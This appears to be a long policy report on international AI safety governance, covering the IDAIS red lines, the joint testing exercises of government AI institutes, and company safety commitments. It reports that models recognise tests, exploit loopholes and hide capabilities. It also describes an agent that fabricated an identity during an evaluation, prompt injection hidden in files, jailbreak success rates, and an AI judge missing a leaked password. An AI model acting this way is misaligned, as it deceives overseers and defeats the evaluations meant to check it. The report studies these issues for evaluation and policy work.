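The Beijing meeting produced a list of red lines, things no AI system should do or make possible. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, described "remarkable agreement" on the lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

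Six months later in Venice, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, set at capability levels below the red lines, to flag models approaching them. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and states could bar further training or release until outside experts approved.

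An early warning for the red line on weapons might be a model that outperforms trained virologists at fixing failed experiments. Such a model might still be safe to release, but its developer would have to prove that with more than test results, because the scientists think testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

The Venice meeting also produced the most detailed plan for cooperation between states. National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans. Countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. New funds would pay for work on safety and verification, and would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. These proposals address four of the five layers of a technical framework (incident reports, tests, thresholds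 and verification), but leave most details to later negotiation.

In Shanghai, the scientists focused on AI deception and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. In London, the emphasis moved from the risk of AI systems acting by themselves to the risk of terrorist groups or lone attackers misusing them. The London statement defines "non-state actors" to include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities.

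Rivals can agree more easily on stopping criminals from using AI for cyberattacks, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have better weapons. The scientists left out the harder subject of how governments themselves use AI for such attacks. They proposed that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for cyber capability, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and might be delayed. The scientists wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

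### Where the texts agree on severe risks

Scientists agree most closely on the weakness of safety tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, more often than they did a year earlier. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected until after release. The UN Panel raised the same problem when it described models that may hide their ability during a test. Casper and Mindermann call the behaviour "evaluation awareness" and conclude that it weakens trust in some assessments. They add that developers now use AI to help run their own safety evaluations, so a person checking the result may struggle to understand how the system reached it.

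For a technical framework, this finding strengthens the case for shared research on testing, because no country has a reliable method to keep secret. But it weakens any treaty that relies on a pass mark. In the port example, a model that recognised the copied network as a test might behave perfectly there and still break into the real one.

The texts agree that the risk of biological misuse is growing but differ somewhat on how soon it could lead to an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were warning that other developers were about to release similarly capable open-weight models without effective safeguards. They thought a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible "within months or years".

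"Could not rule out" is a weak finding, however, and the London statement shows what remains uncertain. Within two years, leading models went from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. But as of mid-2025, they could help non-experts with only some steps of actual laboratory work. A model may give correct instructions that a beginner still can't carry out successfully. The London signatories and the Singapore writers nevertheless both recommend that companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences.

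Warnings about cyberattacks became much more urgent during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues described criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. In April, the London signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would have some attack capabilities that only states had possessed. In July, Casper and Mindermann reported that AI had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. They expected the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to spread and cause disruption within months.

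Newer models probably explain much of this change. The London prediction is also unusually easy to check. If no such group has these capabilities by April 2027, the scientists will have been wrong about the timing. In 2024 the Beijing signatories said that no AI should be able to "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Two years later, according to the London statement, leading systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Even if no model had yet crossed the Beijing limit, there was no agreed way to measure when one had.

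Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. All four processes take it seriously but treat it differently. Bengio and colleagues list it among risks from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Casper and Mindermann treat behaviour that undermines human control as both a practical problem for testers now and an early warning of worse problems. The Shanghai signatories went furthest, attributing to some existing systems both the ability and the "propensity" to resist control. In London, it appeared mainly as one of the dangers still ahead.

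The UN Panel's co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that, at the Panel's launch, Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour and said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. A scientist could agree that there is no such guarantee and still think catastrophe unlikely.

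The Report and the Panel also describe the same dilemma for governments. If they act early, they may choose measures that don't work. If they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late.

### Where the texts part

The four processes differ most in scope and in what they ask governments to do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides its findings into seven domains:

1. AI science and its likely course.
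2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture.
3. Economic effects.
4. Security, systems and the environment.
5. Human rights, information and democracy.
6. Culture, individual autonomy and child safety.
7. Management, governance and reliability.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The report makes no policy recommendations. The Singapore Consensus recommends research but excludes policy research from its scope. Only the Dialogue statements consist mainly of demands on governments and developers, and they have the fewest people behind them, so agreement seems to be easiest to reach when it doesn't require anyone to act.

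Scientists have not even settled on a shared vocabulary. Casper and Mindermann include a glossary with terms such as "AI agent" and "verification", but they present the definitions only as a guide to their own text. They use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification, while the Venice scientists also used the word for checking whether a state had kept its promises. Both meanings are reasonable, so a treaty would have to define the word as carefully as it would define "systemic risk".

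### How much the agreement is worth

Many of the same people took part in these four bodies, so their similar conclusions are not independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel, helped to found the Dialogues and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Russell, Yao and Zhang, the other founders of the Dialogues, are senior advisers to the Report and members of the Singapore committee. Both lead writers from Singapore named above had also worked on the Report, which supplied much of the material for their first draft.

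The Dialogues also suffer from selection bias. Scientists who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy are less likely to attend a meeting about preventing one, and even less likely to sign the resulting statement. The statements are good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists who worry about these risks can agree on wording, but little evidence of how many of their colleagues share the worry.

The Report is better protected against this. Its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan and its writers include Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers known for doubting claims of imminent AI catastrophe. Agreement in a group that includes such sceptics deserves more weight, particularly on tests, where a sceptic and a pessimist can examine the same experiment. Having both Chinese and American companies in Singapore is useful for a similar reason, because they compete with each other and have little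 motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own products.

### The objection that the choice of risks is political

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, rejects the idea that a panel can be strictly scientific when its subject is how countries should use and govern AI. Somebody has to decide what counts as a risk or a benefit and which remedies deserve attention. McNeil argues that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and necessary and asks only how more countries can take part.

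The main example is concentration of power. The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose practical control over it. The Panel also supports more investment in local infrastructure and a Global AI Fund. McNeil replies that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the large technology companies supply the fund with computing power and training, poorer countries may become more dependent on them.

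Before the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The groups wanted different things from AI policy rather than disagreeing about a measurement, so a panel that gave both priorities equal space would still be choosing how to weigh them.

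A defender of the Panel could answer that its findings needn't be political even if its choice of questions was. Whether a model helps a novice grow a virus depends on the model and the novice, and a critic of American technology companies and an investor in them can test this with the same experiment. The Panel also published the evidence on dependence that McNeil uses against it, and McNeil credits the Panel with addressing economic power more directly than earlier UN documents did.

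This answer works well for the findings on tests and misuse, where bodies with narrower mandates reached similar results, but less well for the Global AI Fund. Evidence that poor countries lack computing power does not show who should provide it or on what terms. Under a technical framework, scientists could likewise settle how to measure a danger, but governments would still have to decide which dangers to measure first and who should pay.

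### Whether governments have acted on it

The clearest effects so far are on what officials say. In his foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tied safety to fair access to computing power and data. His government hosted the New Delhi summit the same month, but the summit's declaration contained no such thresholds.

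The Report had fared worse at the Paris summit a year earlier. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recalls that the newly published first edition was discussed in "a back room". The American government then withdrew its backing for the second edition. When the UN Global Dialogue opened days after the Panel's launch, the United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. Bengio thinks efforts to reduce the risks are lagging, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

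China looks more receptive, but the evidence is ambiguous. Senior Chinese officials met the Beijing signatories in 2024 and "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In 2025 the government backed a new national body for AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes that support mainly to China's wish to take part in global discussions, and notes that innovation and growth remained the immediate priority.

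The scientists also can't take credit for China's calls for global AI rules. In October 2023, about two weeks before the first Dialogue met, the Chinese government announced a proposal for an international institution to govern AI. The proposal is included in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for strict limits on AI.

A more promising case came in June 2026, when the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* reports that they said frontier models could reshape cyber capabilities within months and urged business leaders to act quickly. The London signatories had made much the same argument two months earlier. But the agencies have their own intelligence and technical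 staff, and nothing on record connects their warning to the scientists' statement. Both groups may have been looking at the same new models.

So far, no known government decision can be confidently traced to any of the four processes. This may be partly because of what governments asked the scientists to do. Before the nuclear test ban, governments needed experts to find out whether a specific agreement could be checked so that they could negotiate it. At Bletchley, governments asked for a review of the evidence on AI, but no agreement depended on the result.

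## What have the government AI institutes built together?

Scientists from rival countries agree that AI safety tests are unreliable, and the Network's ten members have been trying to improve them. Since 2024 they have run three joint testing exercises, published a list of shared principles and written one set of guidance.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where leaders issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded the Network that November and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of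 AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a note from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Members have since met in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, each time alongside a major academic conference on machine learning.

The Network has no treaty, so it can't make rules for its members or for AI companies, and both can ignore the methods it recommends. The UK government describes the Network's work as exchanging knowledge to help countries align on best practices. Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025 and is responsible for turning members' discussions into written guidance.

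### Three joint exercises

The exercises began with school mathematics and moved on to AI agents. Testing for the last two took place in 2025, and the research papers on them appeared in January 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise published by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Members recorded as running models |
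|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge | 14 in the multilingual test | Singapore, UK, US |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests; hacking | 10 for harmful requests | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK |
| Third, July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents; two unnamed open models for hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive data; hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |

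In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean staff checked whether three laboratories would get the same result when testing the same model. They used a model whose weights Meta had published, so each team could run it independently. They ran the tests with two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to learn how to make such tools work together. The tests were public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Leading models already did so well on two of the benchmarks that the scores would reveal little about the model, but the teams could still compare their results.

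The American and Singaporean institutes at first got different scores for the same model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports 96.4 per cent for the Americans and 89.9 for Singapore. Both teams had shown the model the same eight solved problems and asked it to write out its reasoning. After exchanging code and records of the model's answers, they found that the gap came from different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final number. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off before the last line, or if the software looks for the number in the wrong place.

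Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, which was 0.2 points below the American score, and Britain's was 94.8. In a test of 1,000 problems, the original gap between Singapore and the United States would have been 65 answers, nearly all of them caused by the set-up. The three teams found the fault because they met weekly and could read each other's records. If two governments had exchanged only their final scores, they would probably have argued about the model instead of finding the fault.

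### Testing in ten languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. Each language had up to 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Another AI model then rated each response as acceptable or not, and people fluent in the language checked the ratings.

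Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Other languages usually did slightly worse than English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japan's own tests, planted instructions got past one model's safeguards 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

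The AI judge was the weak point. It disagreed with people on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. A low rate of disagreement can also be misleading. On one set of prompts, Japanese staff compared the judge's verdicts with their own for 400 responses from each of two models. They disagreed on whether a response was acceptable in only 59 of the 800 cases, or about 7 per cent. But in all 59, the judge rated as acceptable a response that people had found unacceptable. It therefore missed more than half of the 111 unacceptable responses, which made the models look safer than they were.

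Most often, the judge accepted a response because it began with a warning, even though harmful content followed. It could also miss an obvious leak. In a French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", and the judge marked the secret as kept.

Human reviewers also disagreed. French and English reviewers read similar advice about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought it was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest, less than a fifth, came from the reviewers. Most languages had few reviewers, and the main scores are based on one run per language, although Japan and Australia ran separate tests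 in Japanese and Mandarin.

Britain led a smaller test of hacking skills. It ran Mistral Large on 40 tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, ten times each in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, ten times each. This time the members had agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect throughout, which made the review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

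### Testing agents

Agents are harder to test because evaluators must judge a series of actions as well as a final answer. In the third exercise, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so a fraudulent payment would not move real money.

Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent had to read. A third type contained a trap, such as a request to publish a set of tweets, one of which included a password.

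*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. A low pass rate doesn't only reflect dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed in execution.

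The exercise used two AI judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The rates were generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, a problem that Casper and Mindermann call evaluation awareness. One of them advised people to use such simulations responsibly while it created a false identity and applied for an American social security number.

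The hacking tests are more useful for comparing laboratories, because Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office deliberately varied the settings. They ran two models on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark, with ten attempts at each. They used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each setting, adjusting for task difficulty.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. On Cybench tasks that it failed, one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) about 81 per cent of the time, but doubling the limit barely helped.

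In the pilot, by contrast, a length limit had helped lower Singapore's score by more than six points. A limit only affects a score when it cuts off work that would otherwise have succeeded. Evaluators can't tell in advance whether it will, so they have to check the records for each model and test.

The number of attempts also affects scores. One model solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the second did so on 45. A laboratory that runs each task once could therefore get a very different score from one that allows ten attempts and counts any success, even if both used the same model, questions and computers. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a shared rule of five attempts might be enough for tests like these.

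### Who runs the tests

An institute can be a member without being able to test a model by itself. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Britain and Singapore ran them in all three, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs.

Kenya's role in the exercises grew. In the second, its staff reviewed responses in Kiswahili. In the third, they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that participants should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

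Canada's record suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. The available reports don't show whether either country chose its role, and they may omit some of the work. Still, this is a warning that a poorer country could join any universal framework and supply translations and local knowledge for years without becoming able to check a rich country's claim about a model.

American participation, by contrast, declined. The United States helped lead the pilot, contributed only comments to the second exercise and took no part in the third. However, the third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, and the United States hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

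### From principles to guidance

The members drew their lessons together after San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, contains eight principles:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
2. Report methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
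4. Check quality during design and again when results arrive, for instance by reading transcripts.
5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
7. State how uncertain the results are, and make tests resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

All eight are sensible but general, and an evaluator could follow them and still choose a different token limit from everyone else. The members also left five questions open: whether an evaluation should always start from a risk model (an account of how the thing being measured could cause real harm), what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI product as well as the model inside it.

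Members wrote follow-up posts on some of these questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more attention to products, because those are what people use. France's institute recommends starting with cheap tests and asking which results would change a decision. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues mainly for openness but recommends withholding dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons or new ways to defeat a model's safeguards. That exception matters because a rival government would most want to repeat the tests on those subjects.

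The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. In it, the Network, under the abbreviation NAAIMES (2026), addresses third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. The document follows the order in which an evaluator would work. According to AISI, it covers:

- setting objectives and choosing suitable benchmarks
- making results comparable, both in how the model produces answers and in how evaluators score them
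- capability elicitation, which means repeatedly adjusting prompts and other settings to find out how well a model can perform
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding errors.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only automated evaluations, in which no person directly scores each answer and an AI model often does. Automated scoring is cheap and easy to repeat, so it was a reasonable place to start. But the joint exercises had shown that it can be badly wrong in languages other than English. Tests of agents, where AI judges did worst, are planned for later guidance.

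### How the guidance would close a gap

The pilot's reading test, SQuAD2.0, gives a model a passage and a question that the passage sometimes doesn't answer. Britain scored the model at 73.3 and the United States at 82.7, a difference of 9.4 points.

The score, called F1, combines two fractions. For a single answer, precision is the share of the model's words that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

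F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "1869", a model that replies "1869" has a precision and recall of 1, so its F1 is 1. A model that replies "It opened in 1869" also has a recall of 1, but only one of its four words matches, so its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.4. Both models found the right date, so an instruction to answer as briefly as possible could raise a score without making the model any better at reading.

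The British and American laboratories gave the model no solved examples. The British gave it basic instructions and didn't ask it to reason first. The Americans asked for reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt. Singapore used the same basic approach as Britain but added four solved examples, and the model scored 77.5. The examples may therefore have raised the score by about four points and the American changes by about nine, although other differences between the laboratories could have contributed.

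Under the guidance, both laboratories would first state their objective. If they wanted to know how well the model could perform, the British laboratory would have to put as much effort into elicitation as the American one. If they were interested in its performance for an ordinary user, the American prompt might be too carefully tuned. Following the advice on comparability would then remove most of the difference in their results, because both would use the same instructions, reasoning step and scoring rule. If a difference remained, the logs would help them find its cause, as they did for GSM8K.

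If this benchmark had measured a dangerous skill and the shared risk threshold had been 80, the model would have crossed it in Washington and stayed below it in London. Voluntary guidance makes such a mismatch less likely, but neither laboratory has to use the other's settings. Formal standards, which come later, could define those settings more firmly.

### Did the change of name narrow the work?

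In December 2025, the members said the new name reflected their long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a move away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. On that view, the Network's subject became wider, because anyone can use good measurement, including a bank choosing a chatbot.

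The testing had always focused on methods. The pilot used school mathematics, and the reports on both later exercises put improving methods ahead of the safety results. Dropping "safety" from the name therefore changed the technical work less than it might seem.

Even so, the change narrowed the work. The first meeting raised money for research on safeguards, while the principles and guidance since December 2025 are almost entirely about evaluation methods. The members also haven't agreed that evaluations should start from a possible harm, which seems odd for a group of safety institutes. And they have gone from testing models together to writing about how to test them. The guidance is valuable, but three teams found the GSM8K fault by running the same test and comparing the results. Another joint exercise would show whether institutes that follow the guidance now get matching scores.

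### Why China is outside

China was not among the governments that issued the Seoul statement of intent. That can't fully explain its absence from the network, because Kenya didn't issue the statement either and still became a founding member. China also had no obvious institute to send in November 2024. Its government backed the China AI Safety and Development Association only in 2025.

By then American policy had become an obstacle. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, says that one aim of American participation is to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST doesn't name China, and the Network hasn't adopted this aim. But it is hard to see the American government welcoming a Chinese institute into a body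 it joined partly for this purpose.

The Association is the most likely counterpart, since the Carnegie Endowment thinks China backed it mainly to join global discussions like these. However, the Association is a coalition of existing research organisations, while the Network's members are safety institutes and offices with a government mandate. China might also need to send one of its state laboratories, so that the other members have a partner that can run tests and take responsibility for the results. A Chinese state research academy has already worked with three of the Network's members on the Singapore Consensus.

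The best argument for admitting China is that Chinese and American companies make most of the leading models. If Chinese laboratories test with different settings, their results will be no easier to compare than the pilot's first scores, and nobody will have the logs to find out why the scores differ.

China would also bring knowledge that the Network lacks. In the second exercise, Australia handled Mandarin and Canada Cantonese. The Canadian team translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This caused problems with some prompts, including one about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright had already expired under Canadian law, so the prompt was no longer a fair test of misuse. A laboratory in China could write and judge tests for Mandarin, which more than a billion people speak.

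Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to joint testing than it may appear, because most of these tests used public benchmarks and models anyone could download. A Chinese institute could have taken part in the pilot and learned almost nothing that wasn't already available.

The case against admitting China is stronger for future work. Elicitation aims to bring out the most a model can do, and on a subject such as hacking, the methods could help an attacker. The risks of sharing these methods with a rival come later, but members would probably become more guarded with each other if China joined. The United States, which has the most frontier developers and has already missed one exercise, might also leave the Network. A larger and more divided group would find it harder to agree, since even ten friendly members have so far agreed on only eight general principles.

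For now, the case for joint testing with China is stronger than the case for admitting it to the Network. The guidance is public, so a Chinese laboratory can follow it without anyone's permission. The laboratory and a Network member could each run the same public benchmark on the same open model, then exchange settings and logs. If their scores differed by six points, as those of the United States and Singapore first did, they could look for the cause together without either government revealing secrets.

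## What do company commitments and technical standards cover across borders?

Companies can accept safety rules that their governments have never negotiated with each other. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, has signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, although China belongs to neither the Network nor the G7. Technical standards can also cover both countries, because American and Chinese delegates vote on them in the same committee.

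### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies. By February 2025 four more companies had joined: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

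In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which works under the guidance of the industry ministry, published separate commitments. The 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed, so the two lists together cover 34 companies. The table compares *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), both from AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

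| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | 17 companies, all Chinese |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Test models before each release or update |
| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain the choice | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Response if a model exceeds the limit | Don't develop or release it unless safeguards bring the risk back down | None stated |
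| Publication | A safety framework, due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Safety measures, and each model's capabilities, limitations and risks |

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments have to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and withhold any model they can't make safe enough. The Chinese commitments require companies to set a baseline, but allow them to keep it private and release a model that fails to meet it. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

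The two texts also focus testing on different subjects. Under the Seoul commitments, companies have mostly set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions on the OECD's AI policy site. The Chinese commitments prioritize testing a model's reasoning and decision-making and its reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. The developer in the port case could meet that testing duty without checking whether its agent broke into networks, though it would also have promised to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The Chinese text is more specific about open models, requiring signatories to adopt safety measures for them.

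Neither text includes a penalty, but governments can turn such promises into law. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

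### Evidence of compliance

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from an American group that evaluates AI models. Six have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment. By that count, 12 of the 17 companies outside China have honoured it, and none of the three Chinese companies have.

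It is somewhat unclear whether Zhipu has published its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed it as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), lists it as unpublished. The later entry is probably right, because it matches METR's list.

Publishing a framework is also a fairly easy test to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition,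 so an outsider couldn't tell when a model had crossed them.

Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, which makes it a hard standard for AI companies to meet. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 54 per cent just by copying its competitors' best practice on each criterion, so the difficulty of the science can't explain most of the low scores.

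The promise to withhold an unsafe model has weakened since Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why publicly, but its clause on withholding models has no exception for competition. If every developer will pause only when the others do, a threshold has no effect unless someone can confirm that they have all paused.

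Compliance with the Chinese commitments is harder to judge because signatories don't have to publish a framework. DeepSeek was absent when Chinese companies renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two were presumably worse. CAICT has anonymised most of its reported results, so readers can rarely tell which company has a problem.

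Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that thirteen Chinese companies have signed further commitments on agent safety. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own risk management framework, then tested Chinese and foreign models with Inspect, the British software used in the Network's joint exercises.

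Chinese industry insiders argue that their companies reduce risks in their own way and shouldn't be judged by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). This argument is reasonable for offensive or politically sensitive content, where local norms differ, but much weaker for the missing frameworks, which Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI voluntarily promised.

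### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD opened the reporting scheme of the G7 Hiroshima Process in February 2025. A company that takes part answers a questionnaire in seven sections:

1. How it identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages risks and secures its models.
3. What it publishes about its systems.
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents.
5. How it labels AI-generated content.
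6. What safety research it funds.
7. How its work serves wider human interests.

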